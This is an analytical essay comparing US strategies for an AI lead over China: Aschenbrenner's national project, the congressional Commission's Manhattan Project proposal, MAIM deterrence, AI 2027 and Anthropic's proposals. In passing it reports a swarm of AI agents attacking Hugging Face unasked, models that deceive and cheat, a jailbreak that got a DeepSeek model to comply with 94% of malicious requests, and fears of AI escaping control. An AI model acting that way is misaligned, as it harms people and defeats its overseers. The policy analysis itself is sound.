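In the Situational Awareness chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner expects the project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and does not insist on nationalisation. It might be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the large cloud companies. The laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the dangerous period had passed, private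 companies could develop civilian uses, much as Boeing used what it learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

Situational Awareness also calls for close allies to take part in the project. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind's researchers, while Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. The precedent it cites is the Quebec Agreement, a secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb.

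Aschenbrenner says his main claim is descriptive. In his view, the government will step in once officials understand what superintelligence is, and the open questions are when it will do so, which allies will join and how competent the project will be. He expected the mood in Washington to change around 2026 or 2027 and the project to be under way by 2028 at the latest. But he also calls it the only sane option, and he gives four reasons for wanting it:

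- **Security.** Private companies probably can't stop China's intelligence services from stealing their work if those services make it their top priority.
- **Command.** No chief executive should control a weapon that might be more powerful than a nuclear arsenal.
- **Safety.** Commercial competition would push the laboratories to rush through the intelligence explosion.
- **Stability.** Only a government can protect data centres from attack, organise an alliance and enforce rules on other countries.

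The argument about command is a strong one against private control, but it doesn't show that government control would be safe. To keep the government in check, Aschenbrenner relies on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders. Harris and Harris also favour government oversight, but they doubt the existing checks could withstand superintelligence. They warn that a political appointee in charge of the project might have more power than any leader in history.

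The case for acting quickly also depends on AGI arriving soon. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare, a legal and security site, that Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. If AGI were ten years away, merging the laboratories now would end the competition between them long before the country needed a single project. Aschenbrenner argues against waiting for certainty, noting that the American atomic bomb effort began with an ineffective committee after Einstein's letter of 1939 and did not reach full scale until December 1941. Security measures also take years, so a government that waited until the threat was obvious could lose the secrets before it had protected them.

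### What does the chip lead do in this argument?

Aschenbrenner concludes from a price comparison that China could afford enough chips, so he doesn't rely on the hardware lead to keep the United States ahead. He wants to protect the larger US lead in algorithms, which China could erase by stealing them. He therefore supports tighter chip controls but puts more emphasis on secure laboratories and rapid construction in the United States.

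To see how much depends on the chip lead, suppose that better American algorithms make each chip ten times as useful, the lower of Aschenbrenner's two estimates, and China then steals the algorithms.

| American advantage in effective compute | If China has equal compute | If China has a seventh as much |
|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 10 to 1 | 70 to 1 |
| After the theft | 1 to 1 | 7 to 1 |

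If the United States and China have equal compute, theft removes the whole American lead. With seven times China's compute, the United States would still lead by about 19 months if only chips mattered, close to the two years Aschenbrenner wants. His argument leaves out that a large hardware lead limits the damage from theft.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the United States could stop China from reproducing. It doubts that software techniques qualify, because a few engineers at the AI startup where its author works took only months to build effective scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks. It considers chips and enormous data centres harder to copy. If that is right, the Manhattan Project is a poor model, because export controls would protect the American lead better than secrecy would.

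A larger and longer-lasting chip lead would therefore make the project less urgent. It could provide much of the two-year margin even if some secrets leaked, and the United States would have less need to put its economy on a wartime footing. But it would not address all of Aschenbrenner's concerns. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training one, and Harris and Harris think Russia may already have enough to run one, even though it could not train a leading model itself. A chip shortage in China also would not settle who should control superintelligence in America.

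A chip lead could even make a merger more useful, because the competing American companies would have more chips to pool. Aschenbrenner wants to "use every GPU we can find" (GPUs are the processors that run most AI models). Whether the US needs a merger depends on China, because the leading American companies should keep a large advantage without one if Chinese compute also remains divided.

The government could also improve security without merging the laboratories, by setting standards, vetting staff and helping private laboratories defend themselves against foreign spies. Aschenbrenner would reply that only a government project could impose strict enough rules, such as making researchers work in secure facilities and limiting their freedom to leave. He may be right about the last stages before superintelligence, but security alone is a stronger reason for close supervision than for combining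 every laboratory.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, made a similar proposal. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. This recommendation is the first of the report's 32, and all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The Commission asked Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give their equipment its highest priority rating, "DX", which requires suppliers to fill those orders first.

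The proposal is more modest than its name suggests. In an interview for Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had mostly left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contractors. Contracts alone would not merge the laboratories or put them under a single command.

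The recommendation also leaves out much of Aschenbrenner's reasoning. It includes no target for the size of the lead, no provision for slowing down and no offer of a deal to China. Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because it allows the leader to slow down, while the Commission's plan is mainly about speed. When Axios asked Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government.

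The programme's target is also unclear. The Commission defines AGI as AI that is "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, but also says it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second, so Congress would not know when the programme had succeeded.

The Commission also gives little evidence that China has an AGI programme to race against. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the Commission's report describes the two countries as "neck and neck" across emerging technologies in general. Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. Preparing for surprises is sensible, but this assumption would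 justify a crash programme whatever China was doing.

The Commission separately recommended strengthening the export controls on chips. It asked for more experts and enforcement agents at BIS, and for a task force to assess how well the controls work. It did not say whether effective controls would reduce the need for an AGI programme.

### *America's Superintelligence Project*

Harris and Harris spent a year studying how a national project might work and what could make it fail. They interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former intelligence officers and data centre builders. They left many of the people they quote anonymous and blacked out parts of their report, so readers can't check some of its most alarming claims.

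Harris and Harris add to Aschenbrenner's argument mainly by examining what is inside American data centres. Chinese factories make many of the transformers, generators and other components, some of which could contain back doors for spying or sabotage. A comparison of the two countries' chips alone would not show this weakness. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. Harris and Harris also believe that builders can't add the strongest protections to existing data centres, so the government would need to plan secure ones well before it decided to launch a project.

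Building clusters in the United States, as Aschenbrenner recommends, would not end US dependence on Taiwan. Harris and Harris estimated in April 2025 that TSMC's factory in Arizona could make the processors for about 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. But TSMC did almost all of its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so most of those processors would have had to go there for packaging before anyone could use them.

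Harris and Harris want the United States to delay China's progress and protect American research before it pushes towards superintelligence. They write that until the country has secured its laboratories, "there is no lead for us to lose". They argue that faster research in unprotected laboratories could help China as much as the United States. Chinese agencies can try to spy on American companies, which American agencies can't lawfully do, so Beijing might learn of a breakthrough before Washington does.

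The claim that there is no lead is overstated. A spy can copy a model but not the chips that run it, and Harris and Harris themselves cite DeepSeek's chief executive, who named the American chip controls as the main limit on Chinese progress. They also want much broader controls, with the government listing the Chinese companies that suppliers may serve and banning sales to all others, instead of listing only those they may not serve. Delaying China is a goal in itself in their plan, so chips matter more there than in Aschenbrenner's.

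They would have the Department of Energy supervise the project because it has experience with supercomputers and nuclear security, but they doubt that the government could run the project day to day. They reject any agreement that depends on trusting China. They expect verification technology built into chips to take years to develop, though it might eventually let each side check what the other is doing. Better intelligence about Chinese progress could give the United States the option not to build superintelligence if nobody knew how to control it. Aschenbrenner gives that option little attention, though it may be one of the most valuable benefits of a lead.

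### How far had US policy moved by late 2026?

The US government has adopted some of the language of a national AGI project without starting one. In November 2025 it launched the Genesis Mission, which brings together the Energy Department, 17 national laboratories, companies and universities. CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission* relays a comparison with the Manhattan Project and puts the budget at $1 billion, half of it from Japan. But the mission is meant to use AI for scientific research, and its budget is tiny beside the $650 billion in AI spending that four American technology companies have announced for 2026.

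President Trump has also signed an order under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to review new models before release, according to CoinGeek. This gives officials some knowledge of what the laboratories are building, but no control over it. On 29 September 2026 he signed another order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in an announcement about an "Era of Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), but changing the name doesn't bring the technology under government control.

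The closest thing to a central command is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Its leaders include the director of national intelligence, the Pentagon's head of research, and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. In the announcement, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), Trump asks them to coordinate the government's efforts and its dealings with companies and the public. He doesn't mention a budget, a merger of laboratories or a government AGI programme.

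Aschenbrenner was right that national security officials would become more involved, and his deadline for the project is still more than a year away. But private companies still own the leading laboratories and decide what to build. The government has used its legal powers more forcefully on chips, through its November rule on rented computing power.

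## Why does Superintelligence Strategy propose deterrence instead?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could let one country dominate the others. Unlike him, they expect China to notice an American bid for superintelligence and disable the project before it succeeds. If they are right, the United States can't safely turn its lead in chips into a monopoly on superintelligence, however large that lead is. *Superintelligence Strategy* therefore recommends Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which each country holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt at dominance. Chips matter more in the paper's other two proposals, keeping AI chips away from terrorists and making more of them in the United States.

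### How MAIM is supposed to work

Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. A country that started this process might turn a small lead into an enormous one. It might also lose control of its systems, which they consider likely if the recursion runs at full speed with today's safeguards.

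An American intelligence recursion would threaten China whether or not the United States kept control of it. If the United States kept control, China would face a rival with overwhelming military power. If it lost control, the AI systems could endanger everyone, including America's allies. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure a rival.

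China would also have the means to intervene. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that satellites can see and that are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most laboratories have poor security against foreign spies. A saboteur would also need only part of the project to fail. The possible responses range from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and military strikes, though the authors think strikes would probably be unnecessary. As a last resort, a state could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

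A government that expects this response has little reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because it requires no treaty, only that governments recognise how vulnerable their projects are. They say they are not advocating attacks, and compare themselves to the analysts who described nuclear deterrence without wanting a nuclear war. But they recommend ways to strengthen the standoff, so MAIM is both a prediction and a policy proposal.

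The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to act before its rival has the weapon, rather than to retaliate for an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. That example is less reassuring than they suggest, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both do.

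Superintelligence Strategy borrows from arms control to keep the standoff stable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want governments to agree not to fortify data centres. They also want the largest ones built far from cities, and they want governments to tell rivals which activities would provoke sabotage and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs consumer services. They suggest that AI inspectors might one day check a site and report only whether it complied. They expect these arrangements to give governments some years to improve verification, and don't want the standoff to last for decades.

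Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to be able to keep out China's intelligence services. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend protecting them against well-financed terrorist groups, and reject the stricter standard of stopping the most capable states. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains why a supporter of MAIM might want weaker security. It lets each country see what the other is doing, and makes cyberattacks effective enough that neither needs missiles. China could also steal American models, which the United States would have to accept.

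### The case against an AI Manhattan Project

Superintelligence Strategy considers three other strategies before proposing deterrence. It rejects a hands-off approach because that would allow chip sales to any buyer and let anyone download models that could help make weapons. It argues that a voluntary moratorium probably wouldn't hold, since armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and governments couldn't verify that their rivals had stopped. It gives most attention to a monopoly, in which a single project tries to get so far ahead that nobody can challenge it.

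Superintelligence Strategy uses the example of the Manhattan Project for AGI proposed by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The paper describes the government using emergency powers to send chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers, many of them necessarily Chinese nationals. Satellites would easily find the compound, and an attack could destroy it. This scenario resembles Aschenbrenner's project more than the Commission's, which would have worked through contracts with existing companies. But the objection applies to both, because the Commission also announced the goal of reaching AGI first.

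Superintelligence Strategy draws the possible outcomes as a branching tree, and the United States ends up dominating China on only one path. That path has four conditions: Beijing refrains from sabotage, the United States stays ahead, its AI systems remain under control, and they produce a decisive weapon. The other paths end in escalation, Chinese dominance or human extinction. The paper claims that escalation is the typical result, but it gives no probabilities, so the tree alone doesn't show this. If each of the four conditions had a 70% chance given the ones before it, all four would hold about a quarter of the time.

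A lead in chips mainly improves the chance of staying ahead. It might also help with control, by allowing the time for safety work that Aschenbrenner wants from a two-year lead. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would refuse to tolerate a lead that large. If so, the lead would make an American project more likely to be attacked, even as it reduced the risk of accidents.

China has so far put up with a large disadvantage in compute, which suggests a chip gap isn't enough to provoke sabotage. Beijing would also have to believe the gap was about to become permanent. Superintelligence Strategy's objection therefore applies more strongly to a project that declares its aim than to companies that keep buying chips and releasing slightly better models.

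Superintelligence Strategy also warns that racing could lead governments to accept too much risk. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the Manhattan Project, set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk, and the calculated risk was lower. A government racing for superintelligence might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of it if it thought the alternative was losing to a rival. A secure lead would reduce that pressure, but only if officials believed it was secure.

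### Chips for states, not for terrorists

MAIM cannot restrain terrorists, who have no large AI projects to sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments limit terrorists' capabilities instead, partly through compute security. Governments would track high-end AI chips, stop smuggling and punish violations. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a LessWrong post about the paper, adds that governments could verify when owners retire old chips. It also proposes security features in the chips themselves, some of which manufacturers could add through updates to firmware, the basic software that runs a device.

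China has its own reasons to take part. A terrorist group that used AI to design a disease would threaten Chinese cities as well as American ones. Superintelligence Strategy compares compute security to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which rival powers cooperated to deny others bomb material while keeping their own arsenals. China could similarly track its chips without giving up its AI industry.

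The paper is less definite about export controls on China itself. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise people who would sell chips to anyone who can pay, including adversaries, and call that position neither credible nor coherent. They compare compute security to export controls on bomb material. In the chapter on competitiveness, they say they will turn to a "restrictive" chip strategy, but the next section is about visas for AI scientists.

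The priorities of Superintelligence Strategy are clearer in its appendix on measuring progress. For compute security, the paper proposes counting the high-end chips whose location is unknown. It would also track the share of high-end chips made domestically and a state's ability to disable a rival's project. None of these measures covers China's compute or the size of the American lead. A licensed sale of H200s to a known data centre in China would therefore not count as a failure, but a single smuggled chip would. Anthropic would object to both, because it wants to reduce the total compute that China can use.

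These two purposes could conflict. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. If Beijing reported where they were, it would help American officials find and close the smuggling routes. China is therefore more likely to join a tracking system if Washington promises not to use it to tighten export controls. Such a promise would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's strategy but would fit easily into one that relies on deterrence.

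### More factories at home

The paper's third part, competitiveness, covers economic and military strength short of superintelligence, where the hardware lead matters a great deal. If AI agents can do valuable work, the authors expect a country's economic power to depend on how many chips it has to run them. A lead would still be valuable under MAIM, which would stop the United States from using its chips to seek a monopoly but not from using them to run its economy.

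Hendrycks and colleagues call the West's chip advantage decisive but fragile, because the best chips come from Taiwan. They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion of the island in the next decade at 10% or more, and they warn that an invasion could give China a decisive advantage in AI. China also spends as much on its chip industry each year as the United States provided through the CHIPS Act, its main subsidy programme. They recommend subsidies for factories in the United States and other Western countries, noting that the original Manhattan Project invested heavily in enriching uranium at Oak Ridge as well as in designing the bomb at Los Alamos.

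The warning about a reversal is reasonable over a decade but too strong for the next few years, because of the chips already in American data centres. New factories would also solve only part of the problem if their chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, as Harris and Harris found in 2025.

Domestic chipmaking is also in tension with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja list the fragile chip supply chain among the weaknesses that make superintelligence projects vulnerable, since a powerful state could block it for months or years. Moving production to Arizona would remove one of China's less violent ways to slow an American project. China could still attack data centres, but if it can no longer interrupt the chip supply, it may have to choose something more dangerous.

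### Does deterrence depend on the size of the lead?

*Superintelligence Strategy* does not rely on a particular figure for the American lead, but the size of the lead affects both China's reasons for sabotage and what sabotage would achieve. The table assumes that an attack delays every leading American project by six months while China's work continues. It compares a three-month lead with a 16-month lead, which is what a fivefold advantage in compute would be worth at the growth rate in *AI 2027*.

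| Case | American lead before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Near parity | 3 months | China leads by 3 months |
| Fivefold lead in compute | 16 months | 10 months |
| Fivefold lead in protected data centres | 16 months | 16 months, if the attack fails |

**Near parity** gives China the least reason to attack. Delaney points out that China is unlikely to lose its power if its models stay nearly as good as America's. Wildeford adds in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could remain competitive by stealing models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could quickly turn a gap of a few months into an unbeatable lead. In that case, China would have little motive for sabotage until a recursion was close, when its motive would become very strong.

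Sabotage is also hardest to interpret when the two countries are almost level. If a Chinese attack delays the leading American project by six months, China moves ahead, so Washington could easily mistake a defensive act for an attempt to win. It could sabotage China's projects in return, and both countries would lose time. The threat is most nearly mutual when the countries are this close, because each has about as much to lose.

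A fivefold US lead gives China more reason to fear the United States but makes a single act of sabotage less useful. After a six-month delay, the United States would still be ten months ahead. China would have to attack repeatedly or do much more damage, either of which would bring it closer to open war. Stealing a model might not help enough, since Delaney thinks China's shortage of compute could keep it behind even with the same models.

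Retaliation would also favour the country with more chips. If the United States had 10 million H100e, China had 2 million, and each disabled 1 million of the other's, the American advantage would grow from 5 to 1 to 9 to 1. China could avoid this only if its attacks did far more damage than the American response, or if the United States did not respond.

Russia shows that a state can threaten sabotage without having much AI to lose. According to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting superintelligence first but might still threaten to attack an American project. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to do so, because it can't compete in any other way. Export controls would not remove this threat, because Russia already has the spies, hackers and missiles it would need.

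Protected data centres are the most serious challenge to MAIM, which depends on each side staying vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, adding several years, and would cost several hundred billion dollars. Engineers would struggle to expand it if the next model needed ten times as many chips.

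The size of the lead matters because hardening takes time. A country that stopped expanding for several years while it built bunkers would use up a 16-month lead. If the national ratio reached 25 to 1, the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's in 2026, the lead would be about 32 months at the same growth rate, and the United States might be able to accept the delay. It could also keep adding ordinary data centres while it built the bunkers. But China would see the construction and have years to respond, and Hendrycks and Khoja think such a project would confirm its fears about American intentions.

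Spreading compute out costs less than protecting it from sabotage underground. American compute is already divided among several companies, so to hold back the United States, China would have to delay every American company that was ahead of it. A national project would remove this protection by putting the best researchers and most of the chips under one organisation. China would be vulnerable in the same way in *AI 2027*, where it makes up for having fewer chips by pooling them at one huge site, which would give American saboteurs an obvious target.

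Deterrence can work whether the US lead in chips is large or small, provided that each side can sabotage the other's AI projects. A larger lead makes deterrence more dangerous, because China would have to do more damage to achieve the same result.

### Would China attack, and would Washington back down?

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

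| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | about 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months, but his definitions imply a higher figure. His claim about Chinese attacks already includes the delay, so the chance of a delay is at least 42%, whether or not Washington then backs down. The 25% is better understood as the chance that China attacks and Washington then backs down.

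The calculation also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat works and nobody attacks. Delaney recognises that Washington might decide not to race if it expected to be sabotaged and then forced to give way, but none of his three numbers measures how likely that is.

The main doubt about China's fears is whether superintelligence would let a country defeat a rival's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might. Delaney answers that a country can isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and that even an ingenious attack might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Wildeford also expects states to be able to protect their arsenals. If Delaney and Wildeford are right, China could rely on its missiles for survival and would have much less need to attack American data centres.

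Beijing might also be unwilling to act. Many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, and strikes on American soil would risk a war with a nuclear power. China might prefer to follow closely behind the US. Delaney thinks the American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but American leaders might see retreat as weakness. They might also think Beijing was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. Washington would find it easier to stop if China limited its own AI programme at the same time.

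Delaney treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable as separate questions. Someone who thinks superintelligence will be very hard to control might accept some risk of war in return for a long delay. Someone who fears nuclear war more, or would rather see America dominate than share the future with China, might not. A supporter of MAIM would advise leaving a data centre exposed in a remote place, while a supporter of an American race would advise hardening it.

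### Is the threat enough to deter anyone?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published the same month as the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter a determined rival. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, stopping an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as having it sabotaged, since it loses the programme either way. A government facing that choice might as well continue and hope the attack fails.

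Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that carries on would face growing pressure, because it would have to spend heavily on protection and its rivals could escalate. Their better answer to RAND is that states should aim their threats at especially risky methods, such as a recursion (fully automated AI research), and leave other AI development alone. A country that gave up such research could keep its existing models, chips and commercial services, but it might lose much more by continuing.

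This answer creates a difficulty for Washington because most leading AI companies, according to Hendrycks and Khoja, are planning for a recursion. To keep its side of the standoff, the American government would have to stop these companies from carrying out their plans or persuade China that the results would be harmless. A Chinese threat would not automatically lead it to do either.

The RAND authors also call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and warn that a government might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, so sabotage can be self-defence. They think the danger of a mistaken attack comes from racing towards superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. A policy of preparing for sabotage could still make an early attack more likely, even if they are right that spies and hackers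 would be active anyway. They also don't show that inspections and agreed limits would come soon enough to prevent such an attack.

Two of the three RAND critics have since worked on alternatives. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances without trying to slow them.

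### Can governments see a red line?

A threat of sabotage works only if governments can tell when a rival has gone too far. Jason Ross Arnold argues in a guest commentary, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that watching a rival's progress is harder than *Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges. He also warns that a sudden jump in capabilities could surprise a government. The commentary appeared in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits.

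Counting chips solves only part of this problem. A large data centre is hard to hide, but observers can't tell from its size and electricity use whether it is serving customers or running thousands of automated researchers. A better algorithm might also let a country begin a recursion with less compute than its rival expected. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to war. Their remedy is inspections, which they argue states have a reason to accept because of the threat of sabotage. But governments would have to rely on spies at the start, when mistakes are most likely.

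The two sides also disagree about how precise the limits need to be. David Abecassis works on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Refining MAIM*, he argues that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and that the current proposal does not fully meet these requirements. He also warns that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits if necessary.

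They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find the limit. Delaney gives the example of NATO's airspace, where Russia is cautious even though it doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead an ally to shoot down a plane.

Ambiguity works in these cases partly because everyone can recognise an attack on a power grid or a jet crossing a border, but a recursion could develop gradually, as companies hand over a little more of their research to AI systems each month. Delaney warns that the United States could advance in steps too small for any one to give China a reason to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited sabotage could itself tell a rival that it had gone too far. That only works if the victim knows it was attacked and why.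 But Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, and Superintelligence Strategy favours sabotage that leaves few signs. A laboratory that mistook an attack for a technical fault would lose some time, fix the problem and carry on.

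## What would AI 2027's authors and Anthropic do with the lead?

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' *AI 2027*, China steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027, and the US president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, the company leading China's national project. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because DeepCent has already cut its main site off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan and neither stops developing AI, so the United States has to decide whether it is far enough ahead to slow down. Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have since discussed the same choice in light of the actual US lead.

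### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, OpenBrain has a narrow lead over DeepCent, the main Chinese project. In mid-2026 China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's. By February 2027 the Chinese project's main site has 2 million H100 equivalents, 40% of China's compute. OpenBrain has twice as much compute as DeepCent, and the other American companies together have five times as much as DeepCent, though the scenario's wording could also mean five times as much as OpenBrain. The model China steals from OpenBrain remains OpenBrain's best for about a month, until OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March.

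AI 2027 later splits into two endings. In the race ending, the narrow lead is the reason not to pause. In the slowdown ending, the United States consolidates its companies' compute and uses part of its lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Both end with a deal with China, so in this story a deal alone does not mean things have gone well.

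The February figures show how much consolidation could change the choice. If OpenBrain moved half of its 4 million H100e to safety research, it would have 2 million left for everything else, the same as DeepCent's total. If all the American companies merged, they would have 14 million. They could give 10 million to safety and still have twice as much as DeepCent for other work.

The real gain would be smaller, because the other companies need many of their chips to serve customers. China could also respond by pooling the remaining 60% of its compute. That would be hard, since those chips run services such as recommendation algorithms and many are in small, scattered clusters. If China managed it, its project would have 5 million H100e, and the merged American project would have 2.8 times as much compute before setting any aside for safety.

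In its follow-up post on China, the AI Futures Project says it worries most about misalignment, the danger that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend. It would most like the two countries to stop racing and agree on an international framework. It tells readers who care more about winning the race that it can't think of anything more important than enforcing the chip controls.

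It also argues that enforcement is cheap. BIS, the bureau in charge of the controls, had a budget of only $200 million. CNAS had recommended spending $57 million more: $12 million on a chip registry and random checks, and $45 million on modernising the bureau. The AI Futures Project rounds this up to a few hundred million dollars and claims that spending this much would decisively win the race.

The money could achieve a lot, though "decisively" is too strong. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, the American advantage would be 50% larger without them. No budget would stop all smuggling, and better enforcement would not affect chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell. But better enforcement would cost the government far less than a national AGI project.

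AI 2027's authors tell the US administration to choose between two approaches. If it wants good relations with China, it should use those relations to negotiate a treaty on AI development. If it wants to "play hardball", it should enforce the export controls properly. Anthropic thinks Washington can do both, and that a larger lead would help it negotiate.

### Anthropic's case for a larger lead

In *2028*, Anthropic asks policymakers to close the loopholes in the chip controls, restrict distillation and promote exports of American AI. It hopes these measures will secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The exports are meant to keep other countries from building their economies on cheap Chinese systems. They also make the loopholes harder to close, because every American data centre abroad is another place where Chinese companies might rent chips.

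Anthropic argues that a close race would make AI less safe. If Chinese models were nearly as good, American companies would feel more pressure to release new models without careful testing. Governments might also avoid regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results, and none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Chinese laboratories also often publish their model weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

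This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse. It is much weaker evidence about whether a Chinese laboratory would lose control of a more advanced system, because a model can refuse every malicious request and still pursue its own goals.

In the favourable scenario for 2028 in Anthropic's paper, the lead is still growing and American companies are still releasing much better models. The paper doesn't propose that they slow down. China's delay in matching these models gives democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules. The lead also attracts allies and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

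A two-year lead of this kind delays China, but American researchers would get more time to make a particular model safe only if their own companies waited before building the next one.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive made that argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He calls for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

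Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

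Amodei says companies would keep training models under this plan. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He opposed earlier calls for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study these dangers directly.

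The essay treats a lead over China as a condition for slowing down. In *The Race to What?*, a critical reply, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei would let companies in democracies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. This lead is in models, and chips are one of the main ways to secure it. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants tighter controls on chips, chipmaking equipment, smuggling and remote access, along with better protection of model weights. Amodei thinks these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

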